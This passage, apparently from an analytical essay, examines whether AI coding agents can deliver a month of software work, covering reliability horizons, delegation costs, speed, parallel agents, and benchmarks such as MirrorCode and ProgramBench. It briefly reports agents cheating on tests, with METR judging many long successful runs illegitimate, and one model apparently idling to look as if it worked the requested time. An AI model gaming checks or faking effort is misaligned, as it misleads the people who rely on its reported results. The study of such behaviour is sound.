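On any of these curves, an agent with a one-month horizon could do at least three days' work with 80% reliability. Its 99% horizon could be anything from a few minutes to a couple of hours. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart at a failure rate of about 0.01% would require more than 10,000 tasks.

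### When delegating a month of work pays

An unreliable agent can still be worth using if it is cheap to find out whether it has succeeded. Suppose the dental company pays an engineer $150 an hour, so that a month's work costs about $25,000. A run of the agent costs $1,000. Reviewing the result takes a fifth of the time that the job itself would take, which is 33 hours or about $5,000. If the agent fails, the engineer does the whole job from scratch. Delegating then saves money on average if

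$$\text{cost of run} + \text{cost of review} < p \times \text{cost of the engineer's month}$$

where *p* is the agent's chance of success.

With a 50% chance of success, an attempt is worth $12,500 and costs $6,000, so the company should try it. A second attempt, with its 1 in 6 chance, would be worth only about $4,200, so after one failure the company should give the job to the engineer. For an agent with a 40-hour horizon and a 19% chance, even the first attempt is worth only $4,800. The review alone costs more than that, so the company shouldn't use that agent even if it were free. When a review takes a fifth of the working time, an agent has to succeed at least a fifth of the time to be worth using, even for free.

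A cheap test oracle, meaning anything that can automatically check whether a program behaves correctly, makes more attempts worth running. For the migration, the old application and its test suite serve as the oracle. Suppose they reduce the engineer's review to two hours, or $300, so that an attempt costs $1,300. The agent with a 19% chance of success is then well worth trying. An agent with a one-month horizon would be worth running up to four times, since even a fourth attempt, with a 1 in 18 chance of success, is worth about $1,400. The waiting-list app has no oracle, so someone has to use it and read its code after every attempt. The company could therefore be right to give an agent the migration but not the app, even if the agent's chance of success were the same on both.

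An oracle can also raise the chance of success. An agent that tests each page after converting it can repair a mistake before building on it. Ord took the good fit of the constant-rate model as a sign that agents were bad at recovering from earlier mistakes, and immediate test results make recovery easier.

Tests are less reliable when agents cheat. Metavert cites a METR report from May 2026 in which reviewers looked at successful runs on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that METR could not settle on its time horizon, which was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. The higher figure is well over a month of work, but a company that relied only on its tests would also be counting cheating as success. Two hours of review may therefore be too little, even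 with a good test suite.

The calculation also treats a failed attempt as worthless, which is often too pessimistic. If the agent has converted 480 of the 500 files properly, the engineer can do the other 20 in about seven hours instead of spending a month on the whole job. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out the damage a serious fault would do if it passed review and reached the clinics.

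METR has started to measure this trade-off directly. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper only below that budget. METR tested six models on a public contest to train a language model as quickly as possible, allowing up to $10,000 per run. Their expenditure horizons were between $0 and $3,300. At the $150 an hour that METR assumed for human work, $3,300 buys 22 hours, far less than a month.

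Volunteers had already improved the training method dozens of times before the agents started, so the remaining gains were hard to find, and newer models may do better. But the agents fell behind people as budgets grew, even though the contest has an automatic score, the training time. The score also needed checking, because apparent progress by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be random noise when METR verified their results.

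## The argument that agents work faster and without stopping

An agent doesn't necessarily need a month to do a month of work. The case for expecting the result much sooner goes like this:

1. An agent takes less time than a person over each step.
2. An agent can work about 730 hours a month, which is every hour there is, while a person works about 167.
3. Many agents can work at once.
4. Therefore, a month of human work arrives in days.

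An agent six times as fast as a contractor would finish the 167 hours of work in the dental company's migration in about 28 hours. If it worked without stopping, it could start on Monday morning and finish around lunchtime on Tuesday. Ten agents that shared the work perfectly would need less than three hours. It is partly true that agents work faster, don't stop and can share work. But the argument also assumes that an agent can finish the project at all, and none of these premises supports that.

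### How much faster agents are

According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks that agents complete successfully, largely because they take fewer steps. An agent can often write in one go what a person writes in several attempts, and it has to look up less. METR doesn't publish exact times because they vary with the agent's setup and the company that runs the model. The comparison covers only tasks where agents succeed, which are probably the ones that suit them best.

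A much larger example comes from *MirrorCode*, a benchmark by the research organisation Epoch AI in which agents rebuild existing programs without seeing the source code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, almost perfectly in 14 hours. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. At 40 hours a week, that is 80 to 680 hours, so the agent was about 6 to 49 times faster. The width of that range comes entirely from the estimate of human time.

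The agent's advantage was even larger in calendar time. Two weeks contain 336 hours and 17 weeks contain 2,856, so it finished 24 to 204 times sooner. Those ratios already include the advantage of working at night and at weekends, so multiplying them by 730/167 would count it twice.

Larger programs can take agents far longer. One MirrorCode run lasted 19 days, or 456 hours. If a person would need three months, or about 500 working hours, to write the same program, the agent was hardly faster per hour, and the time saved would come almost entirely from running day and night.

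The ratio also depends on who the person is. METR acknowledges that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than the people it timed. Someone who already knows the code may be faster still. A speed advantage as large as the one METR's maintainers had over contractors on small fixes would cancel most or all of an agent's sixfold lead.

Companies' own speed comparisons tend to be weaker evidence, because the human time is often remembered or taken from an old plan. An engineer at Notion, which makes note-taking software, told OpenAI that a voice-input feature took three or four hours with OpenAI's Codex agent, but would have taken two weeks two years earlier, perhaps with a colleague's help. That is 80 to 160 hours of work, which would make the agent 20 to 53 times as fast. But the agent was able to study the company's mobile code before writing the web version.

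OpenAI also reports that Asana, which makes project-management software, used Codex to remove an outdated testing library in two weeks instead of at least five years. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, asked Asana how it got the five-year figure. Asana had projected when the job would be finished given its low priority, not how long a team would have to work on it. Five years is 130 times as long as two weeks, but much of that difference reflects how long Asana was willing to leave the job undone.

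### Working 730 hours a month

An agent that ran nonstop for a month would work for 730 hours, 4.4 times as long as a person does. That wouldn't necessarily give it a time horizon of 730 hours, because the horizon measures how difficult a task is. An agent might take one hour to complete a task that takes a person ten, or spend 100 hours failing at a task that takes a person five. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, a set of predictions about AI progress, therefore uses METR's horizon but separately requires the AI to be at least as fast and cheap as people.

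Agents don't always work for as long as they are asked to. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested agents on 222 tasks with instructions to work for a set time, from about a minute to 60 hours. Each task had three versions with different times. On the longest of the three, Claude Fable 5.1 stopped early in 89% of runs, typically after about 30% of the requested time. It kept working longer on open-ended tasks, where there was always something left to improve.

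GPT-6 Astra followed the instruction much more closely, finishing within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs. But in 14 of the 158 runs that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko could classify, it appeared to finish and then put itself to sleep. A long running time therefore doesn't prove that the agent worked throughout.

In everyday use, agents mostly wait for people. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex. The average session stayed open for 8.2 hours, and the agent was active for about 40 minutes of that. Waiting for the person took up 92% of the time, or 64% if each wait is capped at an hour. Much of the waiting came from a few sessions that people left open for days, when the agents may have had nothing left to do.

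Waiting does more harm when the agent is in the middle of a job. Suppose the dental company's agent stops at six in the evening to ask about the old system's session cookies, and an engineer answers at nine the next morning. At six times a contractor's speed, the agent could have used those 15 hours to do what would take a contractor 90 hours, more than half of the project.

A harness can prevent such waits by never letting the agent stop. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Anthropic researcher Carlini describes a simple loop that started a new session whenever one ended. He reports that it ran until stopped, except when one agent accidentally killed its own loop. But an agent that can't ask has to guess, and if it guesses wrong about the cookies in the evening, everything it builds on that guess overnight may be wrong too.

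Agents also have to wait for the programs they run. Building a program from source code or running a test suite takes as long for an agent as for a person on the same machine. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected, commands and other tools took up about 60% of the time between a request and the agent's answer. Calls of more than a minute made up 4% of tool calls but 85% of tool time. Even if the model had produced its text instantly, the agent would have answered only about 1.7 times as fast.

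Other measurements gave similar results. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports that tools take 54 to 73% of running time, depending on the model. In *AgentCgroup* (2026), the model's reasoning takes 40 to 45% of the time, and starting the agent and its isolated environment takes almost as long. The agents in *AutoRAGBench* (2026) had to build systems that answer questions by searching documents. Three OpenAI models spent 60 to 77% of their time on testing, including waiting for results, and less than 10% on writing code.

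Some of that waiting is avoidable. Carlini found that Claude would spend hours running tests instead of making progress, so the harness had a quick option that ran a random 1% or 10% of the tests. The dental company could do the same if its full test suite took an hour.

A full context window rarely ends a run any more, because harnesses summarize the earlier text. Just under 10% of the sessions in *TraceLab* needed this at least once, and those sessions needed it 3.7 times on average. But Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* reports that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, ran agents for weeks and still had to start them afresh periodically because they drifted or developed tunnel vision. Starting afresh also takes time, because the agent has to learn the project again.

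Cost can also end a run. The gotree run cost $251, about $18 an hour, and the 19-day run cost $2,600, a little under $6 an hour. At those rates, 730 hours would cost between about $4,200 and $13,100. That is less than the $25,000 the dental company would pay for a month of an engineer's work, but enough to justify a limit when the agent may be making no progress. Epoch AI now stops each attempt on its leaderboard after seven days or 10 billion tokens, so a 19-day run would no longer be possible there.

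### Many agents at once

Adding agents works best when each can do its part independently of the others. Asana ran up to four agents through the day and overnight, each in a different directory of the code.

Carlini had 16 agents working on one compiler. While hundreds of tests were failing, each agent could pick a different one. Then the agents moved on to compiling the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system. Compiling it is a single huge job, so they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes, and the 16 got no further than one would have.

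Carlini divided the job by using an established compiler, GCC, as a reference. The harness compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest, chosen at random, with the new compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault had to be in the files the new compiler had compiled, and different agents could look for faults in different files. The agents could work in parallel again, but only because a correct compiler already existed to compare theirs with.

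Coordination takes time even when agents can divide the work. Lin first had 20 agents choose their own tasks through a shared file, which an agent had to lock before changing. Agents held the locks for too long or failed to release them, and the 20 did about as much work as two or three would have. A later version had hundreds of workers and one agent that checked and combined all their work. That agent became the bottleneck, so Cursor removed it.

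Lin explains in *Towards self-driving codebases* that requiring every change to be fully correct nearly halted Cursor's system, because many agents would try to fix the same small error at once. Cursor chose to tolerate a small, steady number of errors and suggests a clean-up pass before release. The system then peaked at about 1,000 changes an hour, but a change is not a finished feature, and some of those changes repaired others.

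Adding agents helps less when part of a project must be done in sequence. If 40 of the migration's 167 hours are connected work of this kind, one agent working at six times human speed would need 28 hours to finish the migration. Fifty such agents would convert the files in about 25 minutes, but the connected work would still take 6.7 hours. Even if coordinating them took no time, fifty agents would finish only about four times as fast as one.

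In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) compares this with Brooks's law, the observation that adding people to a late project increases communication and can make the project later. Liang suggests using extra agents to take on more projects instead of trying to finish one faster. If the dental company had ten systems to migrate, ten agents could migrate them all in close to the time one agent needs for one.

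### The share of the work that people keep

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up part of a job helps only as much as the remaining part allows. Let *h* be the share of a project's hours that people still have to do themselves, and let agents do the rest *s* times faster. If people and agents take turns, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{h + \frac{1-h}{s}}$$

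Suppose agents work 20 times faster than people, but people still do 10% of the work on a 167-hour project. People spend about 17 hours on their share and agents spend 7.5 hours on the rest, so the project takes about 24 hours and is finished about 7 times faster. If people do 30% of the work, they spend 50 hours and the agents spend 6, so the project is finished only 3 times faster.

| Share of the work people keep | Agents 6 times faster | Agents 20 times faster | Agents 49 times faster | Agents infinitely fast |
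|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 20 | 49 | No limit |
| 10% | 4.0 | 6.9 | 8.4 | 10 |
| 30% | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

The two outer speeds in the table, 6 and 49, are the ends of the gotree range. If people do none of the work, the project speeds up by 6 or 49 times, but if they keep 30% of it, the project speeds up by only 2.4 or 3.2 times. At that point, the company would gain more from reducing the human share than from a faster agent. People also work office hours, so 50 hours of their time takes more than six working days. The work could still arrive in days, as the argument concludes, but it would take a week or more.

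No one has measured the human share for a large set of month-long projects. The best-known evidence comes from OpenAI's GDPval, which tests models on real professional tasks. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) contrasts two of its results. OpenAI announced that models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts, a figure that counts only the model's time. The paper, *GDPval* (2025), also considers an expert who reviews the model's output, asks for another version if it isn't good enough, and does the task by hand if necessary. With GPT-5, the expert was only 1.12 to 1.39 times faster than when working without it.

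GPT-5 failed many of the tasks, and newer models would do better. But Lijo calculates that even a model that never failed couldn't have made the expert more than 3.6 times faster, because reviewing its work would still take 28% of the time the expert would need to do the tasks alone. Reviewing software with a good test suite may take less time.

In migrations, the human part can take longer than the automated part. Gergely recounts how Airbnb used language models to convert about 3,500 test files. The first 75% took four hours, then a more sophisticated process ran for four days and brought the total to 97%. Engineers finished the last 3% in a week. Those stages add up to less than two weeks, but the project took six, presumably in large part because engineers had to build the process first. Airbnb estimated that doing it all by hand would have taken one engineer a year and a half, so the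 project was still about 13 times faster.

At Asana, an engineer checked on the agents twice a day and reviewed every proposed change. The company reports that the work took a week and a half of engineering time over two calendar weeks, so the pace probably depended on people, even though the agents also ran at night.

The human share can also grow as agents get faster, because faster agents produce more for people to read. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites 2025 data from Faros AI, which analyses software teams, on more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more changes but completed only 21% more tasks, and their reviews took 91% longer. These teams may differ from others in other ways, but the results are what one would expect if writing code sped up and reviewing it didn't.

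*The End of Code Review* (2026) proposes removing this bottleneck by having agents review the code. It argues that agents can already find defects about as well as trained reviewers and at a lower cost, but it presents no new experiment. If it is right, people could have little left to do beyond writing the assignment.

Lijo's calculations show how much evidence a company would need before it stopped checking. In one example, each output takes about five minutes to check, and a fault takes ten minutes to repair if it is caught and ten hours if it slips through. Checking is then worth the time unless fewer than 0.85% of outputs are faulty. To be 95% confident that the fault rate is that low, someone has to check 352 outputs and find no faults. A company could do that with converted files, but hardly with month-long projects.

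Tests can replace much of the reviewing, but they don't specify what to build. As Liang points out, knowing whether an output is correct is different from knowing what the correct output is. The human share could therefore be small for the dental company's migration but would be larger for the waiting-list app.

### When speed helps an agent finish

Speed shortens a project that an agent can already finish, but it doesn't enable the agent to finish a harder one. Carlini's agents never got their compiler to produce 16-bit code, which a PC needs to start Linux, that was small enough to use. The code was over 60 kilobytes, and Linux allows 32. Near the end of the project, new features and fixes also kept breaking things that had worked. Running the agents for longer would probably have produced more of the same faults.

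Similarly, every model that Epoch AI had tested on *MirrorCode* when the benchmark came out in June 2026 failed on the most complex programs, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. In the talk *Long Tasks and Experienced Open Source Dev Productivity*, METR researcher Becker (2025) suggests that longer runs may not help much, because successful agents tend to get their work done relatively early in a run. Making agents more reliable may therefore help more than making them faster.

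Extra time helps when an agent can test and repair its work. In *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026), coding agents wrote tests for existing programs under different time limits. With more time, far more of the tests could run, because a short limit often cut the agents off before they had checked and fixed their work. These jobs lasted only a few minutes. The agents in *AutoRAGBench* had hours, and nearly all completed at least one round of changes and testing every hour. Those that wrote less in each round tended to score higher, which fits the idea that frequent testing helps, although this is only a correlation.

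Speed also lets an agent attempt the same project many times. An agent that needs 28 hours for an attempt at the dental company's migration could make 26 attempts in a month. Most of the benefit would come from the first few, since agents tend to fail repeatedly on the same projects. At 33 hours per review, an engineer would need five working months to review all 26. If tests reduced each review to two hours, the total would be 52 hours. Without such tests, as with the waiting-list app, the agent would produce new versions much faster than anyone could judge them.

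## Rebuilding existing programs from a full specification

An agent can test and repair its own work most easily when it has a full specification, a description that determines the correct output. The specification often includes tests or a working original. Suppose an agent has to rebuild the calendar program that comes with many Unix systems. For September 1752, this program traditionally prints a month with 11 days missing, because Britain changed calendars that month. The agent can run both the original and its own version, compare the outputs and fix any difference, without asking anyone whether to keep the gap. It can do the same for thousands of other inputs overnight.

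Rebuilding a program from a full specification is about as favourable as a month of work gets for an agent, because nobody has to decide what the program should do, the requirements never change, and no customer has to like the result. An agent that failed at this would have little chance of building the dental company's waiting-list app, and even an agent that succeeded might not be able to build it.

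### With tests to check against

MirrorCode, the benchmark that produced the gotree result, has 25 programs for agents to rebuild. They range from small Unix utilities to bioinformatics tools, cryptography software and interpreters, which run code written in a particular language. The agent gets the documentation and some example tests, and it can run the original program on any input. It can't go online.

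Without the source code, an agent can't translate a program piece by piece and has to design the whole structure itself, which in that respect makes the task harder than an ordinary migration. In the AI research newsletter *Import AI 466*, Clark (2026) suspects that this matters more than the coding itself, because the agent learns how an unfamiliar program works only by using it.

Each program has hundreds or thousands of tests. A test runs one command and passes only if the output exactly matches the original program's. Epoch AI hides about a third of the tests on average, because an agent that could see them all could store the right answers in a table instead of writing a real program. The harness includes a tool that lets the agent estimate its progress at any point by scoring its code on the visible tests. A program counts as solved only if the agent's version passes every test, including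 the hidden ones.

Many coding benchmarks stop an agent after it has spent $1 to $10. In its original experiments, Epoch AI allowed a billion tokens per attempt on the small and medium programs and set no time limit, which made the 19-day run possible. The harness summarized earlier text as the agent worked, and no one intervened.

According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest solve rate in June 2026 at 56%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 44% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 32%. When models failed, they still typically passed at least 90% of the tests. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and rebuilt only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

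The models did better collectively than any one did alone. According to passages Clark quotes from the MirrorCode paper, at least one run passed every test on 17 of the 25 programs, and the best run on another four passed more than 99%. No run reached 99% on the remaining four, the hardest of which was ruff, a tool that checks and formats Python code. Only ten of the 25 programs are classed as small, so at least seven of the perfect rebuilds were of medium or large programs.

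Gotree isn't among the 17 because even its best versions failed one of its 2,001 tests, which counts as a failure under the strict rule. The failed test was for a rarely used command that edits date annotations. Most clients would probably accept a program with that fault and ask for a small repair.

The strict rule may also explain why two accounts of the results seem to conflict. The Decoder reports that no model solved any of the large programs, but according to the paper, Opus 4.7 successfully rebuilt pkl, Apple's configuration language, which has 61,000 lines of code. Both can be true if the paper counts near-perfect rebuilds as successes, as Epoch AI does with gotree.

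### Whether gotree was a month of work

The range of 2 to 17 weeks for gotree, or about half a working month to four months, is an estimate by Epoch AI's researchers, not a measured time. To match the original's 16,000 lines in that time, an engineer would have to write 24 to 200 lines an hour. At 100 lines an hour, the job would take 160 hours, almost exactly a working month. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the benchmark's hardest programs would take weeks to months.

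Line counts can overstate or understate the work involved. One of the MirrorCode programs, qsv_select, only selects and reorders the columns of a table, yet Clark lists it at 87,000 lines. That is presumably the size of the whole toolkit it belongs to, and rebuilding the one command would take far less code. An exact copy can also take longer than its length suggests, because it has to reproduce the original's bugs. One engineer who tried rebuilding some of MirrorCode's programs by hand doesn't recall ever passing every test. If that is typical, the benchmark's strict rule sets a higher standard than a competent contractor would meet.

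A program like gotree may also be many short tasks rather than one long one. A reader of *The Epoch Brief* commented that most of the programs are collections of standard functions with little overall architecture, so an agent can write them in small pieces. Gotree has more than 40 commands, with an average of about 400 lines per command. They all need code that reads and writes evolutionary trees, but a mistake in one command needn't affect the others. The part of the work that has to fit together could therefore take much less than a month.

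That objection limits what we can learn from gotree about debugging a system in which every fault hides another. But the project is just as large for a client who needs all 40 commands. The agent also had to divide up the work itself and keep track of it for 14 hours, which is part of what a client pays a contractor to do.

Of the four conditions for delivering a month of work, the gotree run clearly met the one on interventions, probably met the one on size, and fell one test short of the one on completeness. The run is not evidence about the fourth, acceptance, because no maintainer had to decide whether to take on the code.

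### Without any tests

Agents did far worse on *ProgramBench*, a similar benchmark that came out a month and a half before MirrorCode's full results. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) compiled each of 200 open-source programs into an executable, a file that a computer can run but a person can't easily read, and then removed the source code and tests. The agent gets the executable and its documentation, works offline and can write its version in any programming language.

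None of the nine models in the paper solved any program. Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs. The same model solved over half of MirrorCode, so the gap must come mostly from differences in how the two benchmarks work.

| | MirrorCode | ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 25 | 200 |
| Tests the agent can run | About two thirds of them | None |
| Limit on an attempt | 1 billion tokens for small and medium programs, no time limit | 1,000 steps and 6 hours |
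| What Opus 4.7 spent | $251 on gotree | $3.81 on an average program |
| To count as solved | Pass every test | Pass every test |
| Solved by Opus 4.7 | 56% | 0% |

Program size is not the main reason. ProgramBench includes some very large programs, such as the video converter FFmpeg, but half of its programs have fewer than 8,635 lines, just over half the length of gotree.

The lack of visible tests probably matters most. For the calendar program, one of MirrorCode's visible tests might well print September 1752, and the agent would notice the missing days at once. In ProgramBench, the agent would find the gap only if it happened to try that month. But the hidden tests could easily include it, because the agent that wrote them could read the source code. That agent kept adding tests to reach lines of code that no earlier test had run, such as those that handle special cases. Across a sample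 of 100 programs, its tests ran about 80% of the lines on average, compared with 57% for the programs' own tests.

Yang and colleagues consider this fair because the agent can discover any behaviour that a test expects by running the original program on any input. They also checked all 200 tasks and found no test that used a command or option missing from the documentation. Critics dispute that finding, citing seqtk, a tool for genetic sequences, whose hidden tests cover two commands that the documentation leaves out. It is unclear how many of the 200 programs a skilled person could rebuild perfectly under these rules, so a score of zero doesn't show that agents are worse than people.

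Requiring a perfect score makes any undiscovered behaviour costly. The median program in ProgramBench has 770 tests. If a rebuilt program had the same independent chance *q* of passing each one, its chance of passing them all would be

$$P = q^{770}$$

The rebuilt program would pass every test 46% of the time if *q* were 99.9%, but only 2% of the time if *q* were 99.5%. Real failures come in clusters, since one missing command can fail thirty tests, so the true chance of passing every test is higher at any given pass rate. Even so, a rebuilt program can do nearly everything the original does and still count as a failure. MirrorCode uses the same rule, but its agents can see most of the tests and repair what fails.

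The limit on running time had little direct effect, because agents handed in their work before reaching any limit in 98.1% of runs. Some did little work before stopping. The agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.4 called the model an average of only 16 times per program and wrote nearly all of its code in one step. In 39.5% of its runs, it never changed a file after creating it, and it had no failing tests to reveal errors.

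The harnesses also differ, though both are simple. ProgramBench uses mini-SWE-agent, which is designed to give the model little more than a terminal. MirrorCode's harness has a text editor, the summaries and the scoring tool. Neither benchmark varies these factors one at a time, so it isn't possible to tell how much each contributes to the gap.

Six days after the date on the ProgramBench paper, Lieret (2026) announced in *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh* that GPT-5.5 had become the first model to solve one of the benchmark's programs. It did so at two settings for how long the model reasons, once in C and once in Python. By late August, the best public entries passed at least 95% of the tests on 49 of the 200 programs, but every test on only two.

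More recently, Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a results page from a company that tests models, lists a ProgramBench score of 7% for that model, equivalent to 14 of the 200 programs, which placed it third among 66 models. Models can now rebuild some of the programs, but a leading model still fails the great majority under the strict rule.

Scores for Anthropic's newest models can also be misleading. Claude Fable 5 has safeguards that block some prompts or send them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that *ProgramBench* triggered this fallback 100% of the time. An early ProgramBench score for Fable 5 may therefore measure Opus 4.8 instead.

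### When agents write the missing tests

If agents hand in unfinished programs because nothing shows them what is missing, they might do better by writing their own tests first. Factory, which sells the coding agent Droid, tried this in August 2026. It had Droid rebuild each of 24 of the hardest ProgramBench programs in two ways, using three different models (Luan, 2026, *What it Takes for Coding Agents to Complete Large Software Tasks*).

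In the first way, a single agent wrote the program, checked it and decided when it was done. In the second, Factory split the work among three agents that used the same model:

1. Before any coding began, a validator explored the original program and wrote a large set of test cases, with rules for comparing the outputs.
2. An implementer wrote the new program, running the original as often as it liked.
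3. The validator tested the new program and grouped the failures by cause.
4. An orchestrator decided which failures were real and told the implementer what to work on next.

Steps 2 to 4 repeated until the orchestrator decided to hand in the program. The program was then scored on ProgramBench's own tests, which none of the agents ever saw.

The implementer never saw the validator's cases either. It learned only which areas were weak, such as the commands for drawing contour lines, and had to investigate them itself. If it had seen the cases, it could have made those pass and left similar ones broken. The validator could add cases but couldn't relax them to suit what the implementer had built.

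The most striking result came from gdal, a tool for maps and satellite images. Droid with Claude Fable 5, working alone, wrote 17,000 lines in 15 hours and stopped when it judged the work done. Its program passed 36% of the hidden tests. The three agents worked for 197 hours, or just over eight days, and wrote a 115,000-line program that passed 90%. At 100 lines an hour, a person would need about seven working months to write that much, although the original program has far more code for the same functions.

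The second method raised the median score for all three models:

| Model | Median score, one agent | Median score, three agents | Running time, one agent | Running time, three agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.7% | 89.3% | 8.5 hours | 96 hours |
| Kimi K3 | 45.1% | 75.4% | 9 hours | 64 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.6% | 66.2% | 1.5 hours | 24 hours |

Opus models replaced Fable 5 on six of the programs because Anthropic's safeguards had blocked it. The scores are shares of tests passed, a much more lenient measure than ProgramBench's main one. Under that main measure, all 24 programs would count as unsolved, even the best rebuild, a small text-filtering tool that passed 1,210 of 1,215 tests.

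The three agents used far more computing than the single agent, 14 times as much on gdal. Luan argues that the budget didn't hold the single agent back, because it always stopped on its own and a larger budget wouldn't have helped. That is true, but it doesn't prove that the validator's tests made the difference. Factory could have restarted the single agent each time it stopped and told it to look for missing features, as Carlini's loop did with the compiler. Without that comparison, we can't rule out that some of the gain came from working longer.

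There are other reasons to be cautious about these results. Factory sells Droid and was building the same structure into its product. It picked the programs by hand and ran each combination only once, so luck could have affected any single score. The gdal comparison probably overstates the method's benefit, because Fable 5 did unusually badly there on its own. The best single agent passed 58.5% of gdal's tests, and compared with that score the gain is 32 percentage points instead of 54. The method also lowered some scores. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the score on lnav, a log file viewer, fell from 43.5% to 20.6%.

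Still, the median gains are large, and they appeared with models from three companies. Checking also cost far less than coding. On gdal, the validator accounted for 2% of the three agents' spending and the implementer for 97%.

The gdal run also gives an idea of what a single agent tends to leave out. Partway through, the orchestrator sent the implementer a list of about 60 commands still missing or only placeholders. Most were separate features, such as calculating the slope of a hillside or finding what is visible from a given point. The first agent had written solid code for the common features but failed to notice how much else there was. A company can deal with missing features more easily than with a program that is wrong throughout, provided somebody lists what is missing.

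The validator could make such a list only because it could explore the original program. The dental company's old booking system could serve the same purpose for its migration. A validator for the waiting-list app would have to work from the brief, so its tests would omit any requirement that was missing from the brief. Luan suggests basing a new product's standard on designs its users have approved, which means people must first produce part of the specification.

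### Whether the models remember the programs

Both benchmarks use open-source programs, and models are trained partly on open-source code. A model may therefore have been trained on gotree's code and be reproducing it from memory. A company with a private program couldn't expect the same result.

Epoch AI screened its programs for signs of memorisation. Models rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed to rebuild some that did. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation didn't dominate the results, but it can't rule out that memorisation helped. It expects the models' ability to carry over to programs they have never seen.

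The successes on programs that passed the screen are better evidence than the failures, which are harder to interpret. Famous programs are more likely to be memorized and also more likely to be large, so a model might have memorized much of a large program, benefited from that and still failed.

A screen can also miss some kinds of memorization. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* that two pieces of code can do the same thing while sharing hardly any text. To detect this kind of memorization, they compare two versions of a model, only one of which was trained on the code. They give both versions the opening line of a function and measure how closely each result matches the original in wording and behavior. This test is hard to repeat for Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5 because it requires a version of the model that wasn't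 trained on the program.

Another way to test whether agents rely on remembered code is to make them write in a different language from the original, since they can't copy the original text from memory. Yang and colleagues tried this on ProgramBench. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did noticeably worse, as you would expect if they had relied on memory. But the three GPT models each improved by 4.2%, and the other four models hardly changed. Many of the agents switched to Python, which may have suited them better than the language they would otherwise have chosen.

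On MirrorCode, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both rebuilt gotree in several languages, for $100 to $400 each. On Epoch AI's current leaderboard, agents write most programs once in a common language, usually Go, and once in Ada, for which there is much less code to learn from. Using Ada makes copying harder, but a model that remembers how an algorithm works can still write it.

Epoch AI also keeps three of its 25 programs secret. That prevents developers from training models on those tasks, but models could still have trained on the programs' source code if it is public. A more convincing test would give a model the documentation and a working copy of software that a company has never published.

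How much the objection matters depends on the job. In a migration, the agent can read the old source code, so remembering it would add little. MirrorCode withholds the source, so a model that remembers all of gotree is in the same position as an agent doing a migration. Memorization would make the results far more misleading for someone who wants an agent to replace a private program whose source code is lost.

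## Working without help: what teams of agents built and what people did for them

Nobody intervenes in a MirrorCode run once it has started, but Epoch AI's staff did a lot for the agent beforehand by choosing the program, building the harness and preparing the tests.

To judge how autonomous a project was, it helps to ask who set the goal, built the harness, supplied the tests, intervened while the agents worked, and decided that the work was finished. If the dental company buys an agent with a ready-made harness and already has good tests for its booking system, its engineer writes the assignment in a morning and checks the result at the end. If the engineer first has to build a harness and write a thousand tests, the company pays for weeks of work before the agent converts a single page, even though both projects could have zero interventions.

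Two demonstrations from early 2026 suit this count because the people behind them published the code and described much of their own part in the work.

### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

Carlini asked 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to write a C compiler that could compile the Linux kernel. The agents had no internet access. In two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they wrote about 100,000 lines of Rust, which cost just under $20,000. A person writing 100 lines an hour would need about six working months to write that much.

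Each session began in a fresh, isolated environment with a copy of the code. The agent first read the notes and progress files from earlier sessions, then claimed a task by adding a small text file to a shared folder, such as one named after the part of the compiler that reads "if" statements. If another agent had just claimed the same task, Git, which tracked the agents' changes, forced the second agent to pick a different one. After finishing its task, the agent combined its changes with the other agents' work and deleted the text file. The loop then started the next session.

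No agent led the team, and most agents picked the next most obvious problem. Carlini also gave some agents standing jobs. One merged duplicate code, because the agents often rewrote functions that already existed. Another criticised the design from the point of view of a Rust programmer and restructured the code. Others worked on speed and documentation.

The agents produced 140 million tokens. At Anthropic's conversion rate, the compiler's 100,000 lines of code are about 1.3 million tokens, so roughly 1% of what the agents wrote ended up in it. The rest must have been reasoning, commands, notes and code that they later replaced. The finished program would not have fit in even a million-token context window, so no agent could have all of it in context at once.

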